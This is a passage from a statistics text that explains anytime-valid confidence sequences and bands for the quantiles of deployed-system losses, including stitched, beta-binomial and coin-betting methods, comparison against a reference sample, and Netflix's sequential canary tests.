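Hoeffding's 1963 inequality implies that the expected value of exp(λ(ξ(i) − p)) is at most exp(λ²/8). The term λ²t/8 therefore cancels any expected growth, so L(t) is a supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 2/α is at most α/2. The same argument with a negative λ uses the other α/2 and covers counts that are too low.

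L(t) reaches 2/α when the count exceeds pt by log(2/α)/λ + λt/8, where log is the natural logarithm. Plotted against t, this boundary is a straight line. Dividing it by t gives the margin on the probability scale,

u(t) = log(2/α)/(λt) + λ/8,

and the interval runs from the sample's (p − u(t))-quantile to its (p + u(t))-quantile.

The first term of u(t) shrinks as losses accumulate, but the second stays at λ/8. With α = 0.05, the best λ for 1,000 losses is about 0.172. The margin is then 4.3 percentage points at 1,000 losses and never falls below 2.1, so an operator could wait indefinitely without detecting an exceedance rate of 7%. A constant bet has the same weakness, since the doubling bet also loses money in the long run against a 7% system. A smaller λ lowers the minimum margin but makes the interval wider at first.

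The line's second defect is that its margin is much wider than the 95th percentile requires. The 8 in Hoeffding's inequality is based on the variance of a fair coin, so the margin, like that of Darling and Robbins, is sized for the median.

### Stitching lines over growing epochs

Howard and Ramdas fix both defects with a *stitched* boundary, whose margin is

f_t(p) = 1.5 √( p(1 − p) ℓ(t) ) + 0.8 ℓ(t), where ℓ(t) = ( 1.4 log log(2.1t) + log(10/α) ) / t.

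They prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, Q(p) lies between the sample's (p − f_t(1 − p))-quantile and its (p + f_t(p))-quantile at every time t. The two margins, f_t(1 − p) and f_t(p), are equal in this formula because p(1 − p) doesn't change when p and 1 − p are swapped.

The method divides time into epochs, each about twice as long as the last, and uses a separate line in each. The lines get flatter in later epochs, so the margin can shrink to zero. Howard and colleagues, whose general theorem supplies the boundary, choose the line that is tightest at the geometric middle of its epoch, which makes it equally loose at both ends. Epoch k gets a share of α proportional to 1/k^1.4, and a smooth curve just above all the lines gives the formula. Because looks within one epoch share most of their data, dividing α among epochs wastes less of it than dividing it among looks, as the Bonferroni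 corrections described earlier did. The number of epochs up to time t grows like log t, and the formula takes the logarithm of the error share, which produces the log log t term.

For p = 0.95, α = 0.05 and t = 1,000, ℓ(t) is 0.00815. The two terms of the margin are 0.0295 and 0.0065, which sum to 0.036. The interval runs from about the 91.4th sample percentile to the 98.6th. An interval meant for a single look would run from the 93.6th to the 96.4th. At the median the margin would be 7.4 percentage points, about twice as large, because the first term is proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

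As t grows, the stitched margin approaches √(3.15p(1 − p) log log t / t). By the law of the iterated logarithm, the smallest margin any method can achieve in the long run has 2 in place of 3.15, so the stitched margin is about 25% larger. Other choices of epoch length and error shares bring 3.15 as close to 2 as desired, but Howard and Ramdas report that these choices tend to make the intervals worse at practical sample sizes.

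The stitched interval is also loose at practical sample sizes because of how it divides α among epochs. The first epoch covers only two losses and gets 32% of α. The epoch that contains loss 1,000 runs from loss 612 to loss 1,248 and gets 1.3%. The general formula has a starting time m, before which the interval isn't designed to be tight, and the version above sets m to 1. With m = 500, the interval at 1,000 losses narrows to about the 92nd to the 98th percentile.

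### The beta-binomial mixture

The other construction of Howard and Ramdas is a mixture over a continuous range of bets. For a candidate x, let n be the number of losses above x and k the number at or below it, so that k + n = t. The gambler's wealth is

W_t(x) = [ B(gp + k, g(1 − p) + n) / B(gp, g(1 − p)) ] / [ p^k (1 − p)^n ].

B(u, v) is the beta function, the integral of y^(u−1) (1 − y)^(v−1) for y from 0 to 1. The denominator p^k (1 − p)^n is the probability of the observed sequence if x is the p-quantile. The part in the first square brackets is the average probability of the same sequence over all values of F(x), with weights centred on p. A larger g concentrates the weights more closely around p. The interval at time t contains every x for which W_t(x) is below 1/α. One threshold covers both sides because the gambler bets simultaneously on counts that are too high and counts that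 are too low.

Howard and Ramdas choose g based on the sample size m at which the interval should be tightest. For α = 0.05, their rule is g = m/8.21 − 1. With m = 1,000, g is about 121, which has the same effect as starting with 121 imaginary losses, about six of them above x.

After 1,000 losses, W_t(x) is below 20 when between 31 and 72 losses lie above x, so the interval runs from the 928th smallest loss to the 970th. It is 4.2 sample percentile points wide, compared with 7.2 for the stitched interval and 2.7 for the single look. The beta-binomial interval extends 22 places below the 950th loss and 20 above it. It is asymmetric because it uses the exact probabilities of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, for which an excess of tails is more likely than an equally large shortage.

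Unlimited checking therefore makes the interval about one and a half times as wide as the single-look interval. An operator who knows the date of the last look can avoid this extra width. Taga and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Koning and Van Meer that in tractable cases a fixed-sample test can be monitored continuously without losing power. For example, an ordinary one-sided 5% test of the loss limit c after 1,000 losses raises an alarm if at least 63 of them exceed c. The count can never fall, so the operator can raise the alarm as soon as the 63rd exceedance arrives, with the same error rate. However, the test ends at loss 1,000, and a system with a 10% exceedance rate typically takes about 630 losses to produce 63 exceedances, whereas the beta-binomial interval detects the excess after about 255.

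### Choosing the tuning time

The beta-binomial margin shrinks at the rate √(log t / t) and the stitched margin at the faster rate √(log log t / t), so the stitched interval eventually becomes narrower. For p = 0.95 and m = 1,000, this takes more than 600 million losses. The next table compares the methods for p = 0.95 and α = 0.05. The last column assumes that exactly one in ten of the losses so far is above c, and the alarm comes when the lower end of the interval passes c.

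| Method | Interval after 1,000 losses | Losses until the upper end is finite | Losses until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, λ = 0.172 | 907th to 993rd loss | 753 | 753 |
| Stitched, m = 1 | 914th to 987th | 573 | 573 |
| Beta-binomial, m = 100 | 926th to 971st | 83 | 252 |
| Beta-binomial, m = 1,000 | 928th to 970th | 160 | 255 |
| Beta-binomial, m = 10,000 | 923rd to 975th | 413 | 479 |

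Setting m too low widens the interval only slightly. With m = 100, the interval at 1,000 losses is only three places wider than with m = 1,000, and the upper end becomes finite almost twice as early. Setting m too high delays the information the operator wants at the start. Howard and Ramdas recommend setting m near the smallest sample size at which the operator would want to draw a conclusion, because the margin is very loose at sample sizes below about m/2 but loosens only slowly above m.

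For sums of normal observations, Howard and colleagues report that the boundary of a normal mixture tuned to m is 3.0 standard deviations at m and 3.6 at 100m, compared with 1.96 for a single look. A tuning time that is wrong by a factor of 100 therefore widens the interval by about a fifth. They also prove that tightening such a mixture at some sample sizes, without raising its error probability, requires loosening it at others. They recommend mixtures in practice, and stitching only when a closed-form formula is essential. They argue that the longest feasible experiment is rarely more than 100 times as long as the shortest useful one. A monitor that runs for years may exceed that ratio, but judging by the table, the penalty would probably still be modest.

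Later work uses the same tools. *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) treats observations that have been randomised to protect the privacy of the people who supplied them. It gives a stitched boundary and a normal-mixture boundary, and also finds that the mixture, once tuned, is often narrower at practical sample sizes. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates quantiles of the future rewards of a decision-making policy. It tests each candidate value with fixed bets of several sizes and combines them, which achieves the log log rate without a curved boundary.

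A beta-binomial interval with m of a few hundred is a good default for the 95th percentile. Howard and Ramdas provide code for all their sequences in the package *ConfSeq*, so the operator does not need to solve for the interval's ends by hand. The stitched formula fits in one spreadsheet cell and is useful as a rough check.

### Why alarms can come long before clearance

A few losses can be enough to trigger an alarm, but clearing a system takes many more. The lower end of the interval rises above c when the share of losses above c is at least 5% plus the margin, and the upper end falls below c only when that share is at most 5% minus the margin. The share can exceed 5% by as much as 95 percentage points, but even a perfect system is only 5 points below it, so no system can be cleared until the margin shrinks to 5 points or less.

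With the stitched interval for the 95th percentile, an operator whose losses all exceed c gets an alarm at the ninth loss, and one whose losses exceed c 20% of the time gets it after about 100. Clearance is impossible until the margin f_t(p) falls to 0.05, which takes about 570 losses. Before then, p + f_t(p) is above 1, and no sample quantile exists at that level, so the interval has no upper limit. For the 99th percentile, the margin must fall to 0.01, which takes about 3,050 losses.

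Part of this wait is unavoidable. Even an interval for a single look, with an error of 2.5% on each side, needs 72 losses before the largest can be an upper limit for Q(0.95), because 0.95 to the power 72 is just under 0.025. For Q(0.99) it needs 368. The beta-binomial mixture with m = 1,000 has a finite upper limit from 160 losses for Q(0.95) and from 495 for Q(0.99), which is closer to these minimums than the stitched interval gets.

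When the upper end first becomes finite, it equals the largest loss so far, so one extreme loss can put it far above any sensible limit. If a system's true exceedance rate is 2%, the stitched interval typically takes about 1,380 losses to clear the system, and the beta-binomial interval takes about 400. The clearance bet tuned to 2% took about 247.

For alarms, the doubling bet detects a 10% exceedance rate after about 145 losses with a one-sided error of 5%. The stitched interval takes about 520 at the same one-sided level. The beta-binomial interval takes about 255 while also guarding against errors on the other side. An operator with a firm limit should therefore use the bet for alarms and the interval to report where the quantile lies.

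Both methods apply to the correction times from the earlier example. After the first twenty cases, the beta-binomial interval with m = 1,000 starts at 4 minutes and has no upper end, although the sample's 95th percentile is 12 minutes. If the same pattern repeats until there are 1,000 cases, the interval runs from 12 to 40 minutes. The stitched interval is much wider in percentiles but has the same endpoints, because no loss lies between 12 and 40 minutes. An operator's precision in minutes therefore depends on how closely the losses are spaced around the quantile, and a narrow range of percentiles can cover a wide range of minutes.

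### Losses with ties

Many monitors score losses in whole minutes or on a short scale, so several losses can equal the quantile. Suppose a reviewer marks 90% of cases minor, 8% serious and 2% critical. The 0.95-quantile is "serious", but a case has a 98% chance of being at most serious and a 90% chance of being less than serious. So neither the number of cases at most serious nor the number less than serious can be treated as the number of heads from a coin that lands heads 95% of the time.

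Howard and Ramdas solve this by counting each loss that equals the quantile as a fraction of a loss. Here the fraction is (0.95 − 0.90)/0.08, or 0.625, and the expected count per case is 0.90 + 0.625 × 0.08 = 0.95, as required. The operator doesn't know the fraction, but the adjusted count always lies between the number of losses strictly below the quantile and the number at or below it. The interval therefore excludes a candidate as too low only if too few losses are at or below it, and as too high only if too many are strictly below it. The guarantee then holds for any distribution, including losses graded on a scale without numbers, though the interval is slightly wider. The rule for alarms stays the same, since a loss equal to c is not an exceedance.

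### Intersecting the intervals

If all the intervals contain the true quantile simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, then their overlap contains it with at least that probability too. The operator can therefore report the *running intersection*, which extends from the highest lower end so far to the lowest upper end so far. It is never wider than the current interval and, unlike that interval, it never widens as new losses arrive. The first alarm comes at the same loss with or without intersection, because the highest lower end first passes c when some interval's lower end first does. The same is true of the first clearance.

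The intersection becomes empty if two intervals from different times have no value in common. If the losses are independent draws from one distribution, this happens with probability at most α, because the true quantile would have to lie outside at least one interval. An empty intersection is therefore evidence against that assumption, at the same error level as any other alarm.

Suppose a system's exceedance rate is 2% for the first 2,000 losses and 20% afterwards. The stitched interval falls entirely below c at about loss 1,380, which clears the system. Its lower end rises above c at about loss 2,780, some 780 losses after the change, and by then the intersection must be empty.

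While the quantile is moving, the intersection can become very narrow before it becomes empty, and an operator would read this as high precision. Howard and Ramdas warn that these narrow intervals may be harder to detect than empty ones. Howard and colleagues describe one remedy, which they attribute to a commercial platform for online experiments: discard all earlier data when the intersection becomes empty. They object that the reported interval then jumps from high precision to almost none, and that it may have misled people just before the reset. When the quantile may drift, they prefer the intervals without intersection. An operator can still compute the intersection in the background and treat an empty one as a warning that the losses no longer come from one distribution.

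## Bounding all quantiles at the same time

With the intervals described so far, the operator can choose the loss limit c after seeing the data but must fix the quantile level p in advance. Suppose an operator has been monitoring the 95th percentile and then notices that the 98th looks high. A 95% interval for Q(0.98) would not have its usual guarantee, because the operator picked that level for looking high, and every other level they might have picked was another chance of error. A *confidence band* lets the operator choose p after seeing the data too. It gives a lower and an upper bound on the distribution function F(v) for every value v, and all the bounds hold together, at all times, with probability at least 1 − α.

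A band that bounds F everywhere also bounds every quantile. If the band puts F(12) below 0.95, then Q(0.95) is above 12. The band also bounds the rate of exceeding any limit c, since that rate is 1 − F(c). The operator can therefore choose the quantile level p and the limit c after seeing the losses.

Some risk measures require bounds on the whole tail, even if the operator never changes which measure to monitor. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) treats value-at-risk, expected shortfall and other weighted averages of quantiles as functions of the loss distribution, so one confidence band for that distribution bounds them all. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that bounds obtained this way often overestimate the risk. An upper bound on expected shortfall also requires a known maximum loss, because no sample can rule out a rare, enormous loss.

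### From one look to all looks

Let F̂_t(v) be the share of the first t losses that are at most v. For a single look at a sample size chosen beforehand, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives

P( |F̂_t(v) − F(v)| > √(log(2/α)/(2t)) for some v ) ≤ α.

The inequality holds for every distribution. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz published it in 1956 without the best constant, which Massart supplied in 1990. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) removes the restriction of the one-sided version to small enough error probabilities. At 1,000 losses and α = 0.05, the radius is 0.043, compared with a margin of 0.031 for an ordinary interval for the median alone. The increase is surprisingly small for covering infinitely many values because F̂_t and F can only rise as v grows, so their difference can't change much between neighbouring values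 unless many losses lie there.

Howard and Ramdas extend the inequality to all times. With α = 0.05, the probability that F̂_t(v) ever differs from F(v), at any v and any t, by more than

0.85 √( (log log(et) + 8.12) / t )

is at most 5%.

The proof divides time into epochs, each ending at a sample size about 1% larger than the one it starts from. An inequality due to James bounds the chance of a large deviation at some point in an epoch by twice the chance of a slightly smaller one at its end. This works because 1% more data rarely cancels a large deviation, so one that appears partway through an epoch will still be visible at the end at least half the time. The DKW inequality then bounds the chance of a deviation at the end.

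The log log term raises the threshold just fast enough for these chances to have a finite sum. The chance for epoch k shrinks like 1/(1 + 0.01k)^1.25, and the total over all epochs and both directions is at most 1612 e^(−1.25C), where C is the constant inside the square root. The factor 1612 is 4 × 403, where 403 bounds the sum over epochs, and it is large because there are many short epochs. Since the bound falls exponentially in C, C = 8.3 is enough to bring the total down to 5%, and a numerical search over epoch lengths lowers the required C to 8.12.

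Older bands applied the DKW inequality separately at every t and added up the error probabilities. Howard and Ramdas compare their band with one of this kind from 2015, both starting at loss 32. At 1,000 losses the older radius is 0.095 and theirs is 0.083, so the older one is 14% larger. At a million losses both radii are far smaller, but the older one is 44% larger.

### The price at the 95th percentile

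When monitoring starts at the first loss, the radius at 1,000 losses is 0.086, twice the single-look radius. The ratio is still only 2.06 at a million losses. The stitched interval for one quantile chosen in advance has a margin of 0.036.

The interval for Q(0.95) has no upper end until the radius drops below 0.05, which takes about 2,980 losses. Even the single-look band needs 738 losses to reach that radius. For Q(0.99), the anytime-valid radius must drop below 0.01, which takes about 77,000 losses.

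With the twenty correction times repeated until there are 1,000 cases, the band gives Q(0.95) a lower bound of 9 minutes and no upper bound. On the same data, the interval for one preselected quantile ran from 12 to 40 minutes, and the band needs about 3,000 cases to match it. The band's lower bounds on the quantiles beyond the 95th percentile average 9.9 minutes, so it shows only that the expected shortfall is at least 9.9 minutes, although the sample's expected shortfall is 40 minutes.

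An operator can narrow the band slightly by ignoring its early part. Howard and Ramdas allow a starting time m, which replaces log log(et) with log log(et/m). With m = 500, the radius at 1,000 losses falls from 0.086 to 0.079, but the guarantee no longer covers checks made before loss 500.

### Why a constant radius wastes data in the tail

The band has the same radius at every v, so, like the margin of Darling and Robbins, it is sized for the middle of the distribution, where the sample share F̂_t(v) varies most. The middle rarely matters when monitoring losses. At 1,000 losses, a radius of 0.086 is 5.4 standard deviations of that share at the median, 12 at the 95th percentile and 27 at the 99th.

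Tighter bounds for the tails exist when the data are examined only once. Reeve proves a local version of the DKW inequality, in which the radius depends on the part of the distribution being covered. At 1,000 losses, the radius is about 0.027 for all values above the true 90th percentile, compared with 0.043 for the whole distribution. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) describes a band whose width at the extreme ends shrinks roughly like (log log n)/n with n observations, much faster than the 1/√n of the DKW band.

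### Double stitching

Howard and Ramdas bound all quantiles at all times with a method they call *double stitching*. The stitched interval for one quantile used a separate straight line in each epoch. Double stitching also divides the quantile levels into a grid, and gives each combination of epoch and grid level its own line and its own share of α. The grid levels are evenly spaced on the scale log(p/(1 − p)), so they are closer together near 0 and 1, and the grid gets finer in later epochs. For a level between two grid points, the proof uses the bound at the next grid point plus the distance to that point.

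For p of at least 0.5, the upper margin is

[ 0.72 √(p(1 − p)t) + 1.5 √(p(1 − p) t ℓ) + 0.81 ℓ ] / t,

where ℓ = 1.4 log log(2.1t) + 1.4 log(√t log(p/(1 − p)) + 1) + log(72/α).

The first term accounts for the gaps between grid levels. The other two have the same form as the margin for a single quantile, but ℓ now includes a correction for the number of grid levels.

At 1,000 losses, the double-stitched margin is 0.095 at the median, slightly wider than the constant radius, but 0.060 at p = 0.95 and 0.036 at p = 0.99. The upper end for Q(0.95) becomes finite after about 1,390 losses instead of 2,980, and for Q(0.99) after about 8,000 instead of 77,000. The double-stitched margin shrinks at the rate √(log t / t), slower than the constant radius's √(log log t / t), so the constant radius eventually becomes smaller at every fixed level. At the sample sizes of most monitors, double stitching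 is clearly better in the tail.

### Coin-betting bands

Clerico, Flynn and Rebeschini get a narrower band in *Uniform mean estimation for monotonic processes* (2025; published in *Statistics & Probability Letters* in 2026) by placing one of the gamblers from the earlier sections at each value v. Each gambler bets on whether the next loss will be at or below v, which has true probability F(v). The losses must lie between 0 and 1. If they don't, the operator can map them into that range with any increasing function chosen before seeing the data, such as v/(v + 10) for correction times in minutes.

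The average wealth of these gamblers is a martingale that starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality it stays below 1/α forever with probability at least 1 − α. This doesn't limit any single gambler, because one gambler among infinitely many has no effect on the average. But in any stretch of values of length g, at least one gambler must have wealth below 1/(αg), or that stretch alone would bring the average to 1/α or more. Since F never decreases, an upper bound on F at that gambler's value also holds everywhere to its left. A stretch to the right of v therefore gives an upper bound on F(v), and a stretch to the left gives a lower bound. We don't know which gambler in the stretch has wealth below 1/(αg), so the band uses a bound that is valid for all of them.

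No one has to simulate the gamblers. They follow a betting rule whose wealth after t losses is never less than 1/(2√t) of what the best constant bet, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. For yes-or-no outcomes, the logarithm of that best wealth is t × D(F̂_t(v), F(v)), where

D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The upper bound on F(v) is therefore the largest b for which

t × D(F̂_t(v + g), b) ≤ log( 2√t / (αg) ),

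and the operator may use whichever g gives the lowest bound. Only the points just before an observed loss can be best, so a computer has at most t of them to check. The width adapts to the variance because D(a, b) grows much faster near 0 and 1 than in the middle, for the same distance between a and b.

If the map spreads the losses evenly between 0 and 1, the margins for Q(0.95) at 1,000 losses are about 0.033 above and 0.041 below. The stitched interval's margin is close to these, at 0.036, but it covers only one level. A poor map widens the margins only slightly because g appears inside a logarithm. If the map squeezes the losses around the 95th percentile into a hundredth of the space, the margins grow to about 0.037 and 0.048. For the 1,000 correction times, with the map v/(v + 10), the band gives 12 to 40 minutes, the same as the interval for one preselected quantile.

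Clerico and colleagues compared their band with both of Howard and Ramdas's on samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 draws from one artificial distribution. Theirs was tighter than double stitching at every sample size. The constant-width band was much looser near 0 and 1, but slightly tighter in the middle on the largest sample. A test on one distribution is weak evidence, though the calculations above for the 95th percentile agree with it. Because of the factor 2√t, Clerico and colleagues' band can't shrink faster than √(log t / t). They mention a better betting rule that would fix this but make the formula more complicated. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) doesn't use the map. Its band depends only on the order of the losses and remains valid when their distribution changes.

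### When a short list of quantiles is cheaper

An operator who can name K quantiles in advance doesn't need a band. They can apply the Bonferroni correction (a union bound) to the quantiles instead of the looks, giving each quantile its own confidence sequence at level α/K. The margin grows slowly with K because K enters only through a logarithm. At 1,000 losses, the stitched margin for Q(0.95) is 0.036 when it is the only quantile, 0.040 when it is one of five and 0.047 when it is one of a hundred.

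The next table compares the options at p = 0.95 and α = 0.05. The first two rows use the beta-binomial interval tuned to 1,000 losses. The coin-betting row assumes a map that spreads the losses evenly, and the upper end counts as finite once it is within 0.01 of the largest loss on the mapped scale. The last column again assumes that exactly one loss in ten is above c.

| Method | Interval for Q(0.95) after 1,000 losses | Losses until the upper end is finite | Losses until the alarm |
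|---|---|---|---|
| One quantile | 928th to 970th loss | 160 | 255 |
| Five listed quantiles | 924th to 973rd | 190 | 330 |
| Coin-betting band | 909th to 983rd | 215 | 690 |
| Double stitching | 889th, no upper end | 1,390 | 1,420 |
| Constant-width band | 865th, no upper end | 2,980 | 2,980 |

Choosing the quantile late therefore makes the time to an alarm about 2.7 times as long with the best of the bands, and nearly 12 times as long with the constant-width one. Listing five quantiles makes it 1.3 times as long.

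Confidence sequences for a short list of levels also bound the quantiles between those levels. Q(0.97) is at least Q(0.95) and at most Q(0.99), so it lies between the lower end of the interval for Q(0.95) and the upper end of the interval for Q(0.99). This range is wide if the losses are spread out between those two percentiles, and then a denser list helps. The union bound is the better choice for a dashboard that shows the same few percentiles every day.

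The band is worth its wider margins when nobody can list the quantiles of interest in advance, for example when an investigator will search the tail for the worst point, or when the target is an average over the tail. An operator can also combine a tight bound on one quantile with a band over the rest by splitting α unevenly. Giving 0.04 to the quantile that has a loss limit raises its stitched margin at 1,000 losses only from 0.0360 to 0.0366. The remaining 0.01 goes to a coin-betting band over all other quantiles, with margins at the 95th percentile of about 0.034 above and 0.044 below. Monitoring of the loss limit is then almost as fast, and the operator can still examine any other percentile without invalidating the guarantee.

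## Comparing deployed losses with a reference sample or an older version

Operators often can't justify a particular loss limit on its own. Instead, they have a *reference sample*, a set of losses collected before deployment or from an older version, and want to know whether the bad cases have become worse by more than some tolerance. Setting c at the reference sample's own 95th percentile can cause false alarms. The sample percentile falls below the true one about half the time, and an unchanged system then exceeds c in more than 5% of cases. A sequential test that runs long enough will detect this excess and raise an alarm.

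### An upper bound on the past and a lower bound on the present

Podkopaev and Ramdas test the hypothesis that the mean deployed loss is at most the mean reference loss plus a tolerance chosen in advance. They compute an upper confidence bound on the reference mean once, from the reference sample. They also compute a lower bound on the deployed mean that is valid at all times, and update it after every loss or batch of losses. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

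Each bound gets half of the false-alarm level α. If the hypothesis is true, the running bound can exceed the reference bound by more than the tolerance only if the reference bound is below the true reference mean or the running bound rises above the true deployed mean at some time. Each of these errors has probability at most α/2, so a false alarm has probability at most α.

The reference bound makes the test less sensitive. In a simulated classification problem, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 reference outcomes and a tolerance of 0.05 on the error rate. The upper bound was about 0.025 above the estimate, so the error rate had to rise by about 0.075 before an alarm was likely.

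They tested for harm rather than for any change in the data because many changes are harmless. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it blurred images, images with a zigzag drawn across them, and images in which the digit had moved. Only the images with moved digits consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, although that change arguably looks the mildest of the three to a person.

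They also tried a monitor that bets against the hypothesis that all the data come from one distribution. It has no reference sample and compares each case only with earlier ones. When the simulated data had already shifted by the first deployed case, this monitor didn't detect the shift, because the shifted data were consistent with one another. It also responded in much the same way to slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift.

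### The same alarm for a quantile

For the 95th percentile, the upper reference bound is one of the reference losses. Suppose there are 2,000 of these, drawn independently from cases not used in training or tuning the system. The k-th smallest is below the true Q(0.95) only if at least k of the losses are. The number of losses below Q(0.95) is at most a binomial count with mean 1,900 and standard deviation 9.7. This count is at least 1,920 with probability 2.0% and at least 1,919 with probability 2.6%, so the 1,920th smallest loss is the lowest one that is an upper bound on the reference percentile with at least 97.5% confidence.

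The operator sets c to that loss and runs the exceedance test on the deployed losses. The alarm is at a wealth of 40 instead of 20, since only 0.025 of the false-alarm allowance is left. If the deployed 95th percentile is no higher than the reference one and the reference bound held, c is at or above both percentiles. Each deployed loss then exceeds c with probability at most 5%, so the wealth is a supermartingale. The total false-alarm probability is at most 5%, with 2.5% for a failed reference bound and 2.5% for the test.

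Of the 2,000 reference losses, 80 are above this c, so an unchanged system exceeds c about 4% of the time. The test tolerates a rate of 5%, so it can't be expected to detect a small increase that leaves the rate at or below 5%. The next table assumes a change that multiplies the rate of exceeding every high value by the same factor. The fourth column shows how high the rate of exceeding the old 95th percentile, originally 5%, must rise before the test can be expected to raise an alarm eventually. The last column assumes that this rate has doubled to 10% and that the gambler uses the best constant bet.

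| Reference losses | Limit c | Unchanged system exceeds c | Rate needed for an eventual alarm | Losses to alarm after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 485th smallest | 3.2% | 7.8% | 1,970 |
| 2,000 | 1,920th | 4.0% | 6.2% | 430 |
| 10,000 | 9,543rd | 4.6% | 5.5% | 250 |
| Percentile known exactly | the percentile | 5.0% | 5.0% | 145 |

These figures are for a typical reference sample, and a lucky or unlucky one shifts them noticeably. With 2,000 reference losses, the test will usually never detect a rise from 5% to 6%, which a test with a known limit would detect after about 3,000 losses. Extra reference losses are worth collecting when they are easy to get, because deployed losses are the ones that hurt users. Going from 500 to 2,000 reference losses reduces the number of deployed losses needed for detection by about 1,500.

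An even split of α is close to the best here. Giving 0.01 to the reference bound and 0.04 to the running test increases the wait after a doubling from 430 losses to about 450, and the reverse split increases it to about 480.

An operator can also follow the procedure for the mean more closely and wait for the lower end of the deployed confidence sequence to pass c. With the beta-binomial interval tuned to 1,000 losses, this takes about 650 losses. The bet is faster, but the interval also gives an estimate of the new percentile.

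### Tolerance in loss units or in exceedance rate

A tolerance in loss units is added to the limit c, so an operator who would accept two extra minutes of correction time uses c + 2. A relative tolerance multiplies the limit, for example by 1.1, but has no effect if the reference percentile is zero. A tolerance in exceedance rate keeps c and changes the rate the gambler bets against, say from 5% to 7%, so the hypothesis becomes that the deployed 93rd percentile is no higher than the old 95th.

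A tolerance in loss units is misleading where the distribution function is flat, that is, where few losses fall near the quantile. In the list of correction times, 5% of cases take 40 minutes and the next longest take 12. If the share of 40-minute cases rises to 5.5%, the 95th percentile jumps from 12 to 40 minutes, a larger increase than even a 20-minute tolerance allows.

Tolerances on the exceedance rate are misleading where the distribution function is steep. Suppose response times are spread evenly between 2.0 and 2.2 seconds, so that the 95th percentile is 2.19. If every response slows by 0.1 seconds, the share above 2.19 rises from 5% to 55%. The monitor would raise an alarm within a few responses about a delay that users might not notice.

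The two tolerances can be combined in a single test. The operator adds two minutes to c and lets the gambler bet against a rate of 7%. An alarm then means that more than 7% of cases are worse than the old 95th percentile by over two minutes, which neither a jump across a gap nor a tiny uniform slowdown can cause. Using both tolerances is a sensible default for numerical losses. Some software tests use similar rules. *AdapBench* (2026), a method for timing small pieces of code, reports a change only when the whole confidence sequence lies beyond a 3% band. *AgentAssay* (2026), which tests AI agents for loss of quality between versions, requires both statistical significance and an effect larger than a set tolerance.

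Ties cause a worse problem. If the twenty correction times repeat until there are 2,000 reference cases, the 1,920th smallest loss, c, is 40 minutes. The alarm would never trigger even if every deployed case took 40 minutes, because only losses above c count as exceedances. For the reviewer who marks 2% of cases critical, the 95th percentile stays at "serious" until critical cases pass 5%, so their rate could more than double unnoticed.

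A reference sample and deployed losses can be compared by how often each exceeds a value v, fixed in advance from a written standard or a separate set of old losses. Whether a loss exceeds v is a yes-or-no outcome, so the procedure for the mean applies directly. If 40 of 2,000 reference losses exceed v, the 97.5% upper bound on the rate is 2.7%. The betting test then checks whether the deployed rate is above 2.7% plus any tolerance. If the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the alarm takes about 1,300 cases.

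Fixing v in advance also helps when there are no ties. If 100 of the 2,000 reference losses exceed v, the upper bound on the rate is about 6.05%, and the test detects a doubling to 10% after about 320 losses instead of 430. It is faster because v is below the 1,920th loss, so more deployed losses exceed it. However, v must be near the percentile of interest, and the operator must choose it without using the reference sample.

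### Release tests at Netflix

Software companies often compare a new version with the old one while both are running. In a *canary test*, a small random group of users gets the new version, and the company withdraws it if it does worse than the old version in a control group. Engineers at Netflix used to judge these tests with statistics meant for a single look at the data, but developers computed those statistics repeatedly to catch faults early. Lindon and colleagues replaced them with a sequential test.

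Netflix rejected the mean as the target because the average delay can stay the same while the viewers who already wait longest wait even longer. Developers don't agree on the function that turns delay into harm, but they all agree that harm never falls as delay rises. One distribution has an expected harm no greater than another's under every such function exactly when it is *stochastically smaller*, meaning that for every value x, its share of delays at or below x is at least as large. Netflix therefore tests the hypothesis that the new version's delays are stochastically no larger than the old version's, which doesn't require choosing a harm function.

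The test computes the constant-width confidence band described earlier for each version, at level 1 − α/2. It rejects the hypothesis when the new version's band lies entirely below the old one's at some x. The new version may still be better at other values of x. For example, a release could shorten ordinary delays but lengthen the longest ones, and a developer would then have to weigh one against the other.

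A test that can only reject would run forever on a good release. Lindon and colleagues add a rule that stops the test and accepts near-equality when the bands show that the new version's distribution function is nowhere more than a tolerance τ below the old one's. The rule also limits the sample size, to about 52,000 delays per version when τ = 0.05 and α = 0.05.

This rule offers little protection for the tail. The share of losses above the old 95th percentile could rise from 5% to nearly 10% in a new version whose distribution function is still within 0.05 of the old one at every value. To accept a release based on its tail, the operator needs τ of about 0.01, which can require up to about 1.3 million losses per version. For a single percentile, the clearance bet or the interval for that percentile is a better choice.

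Lindon and colleagues describe two faults that the test detected. In one, a change to the application lengthened the delay before playback. The sequential p-value fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the bands for the increase ran from 11 to 255 milliseconds at the median and from 51 to 635 milliseconds at the 75th percentile. No quantile was significantly lower in the new version.

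In the other case, a bug stopped films from playing at all on several kinds of device. Failed playback has no delay to record, so a monitor of delays alone would have missed the bug. Netflix also logs every successful start, and the engineers applied the same test to the time between successive starts. The p-value fell below 0.01 after 11 seconds. Any loss monitor will similarly miss the worst cases when they produce no recorded loss, for example because users give up before anyone scores the output.

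The earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases. The company selected these two successes, so they don't give a detection rate, and detection speed depends heavily on traffic. By the band formula at α = 0.05, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of delays above the old 95th percentile takes about 13,000 delays per version. A large streaming service collects that many quickly, but a system that handles 300 cases a month would need more than three years.

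### Faster comparisons between two live versions

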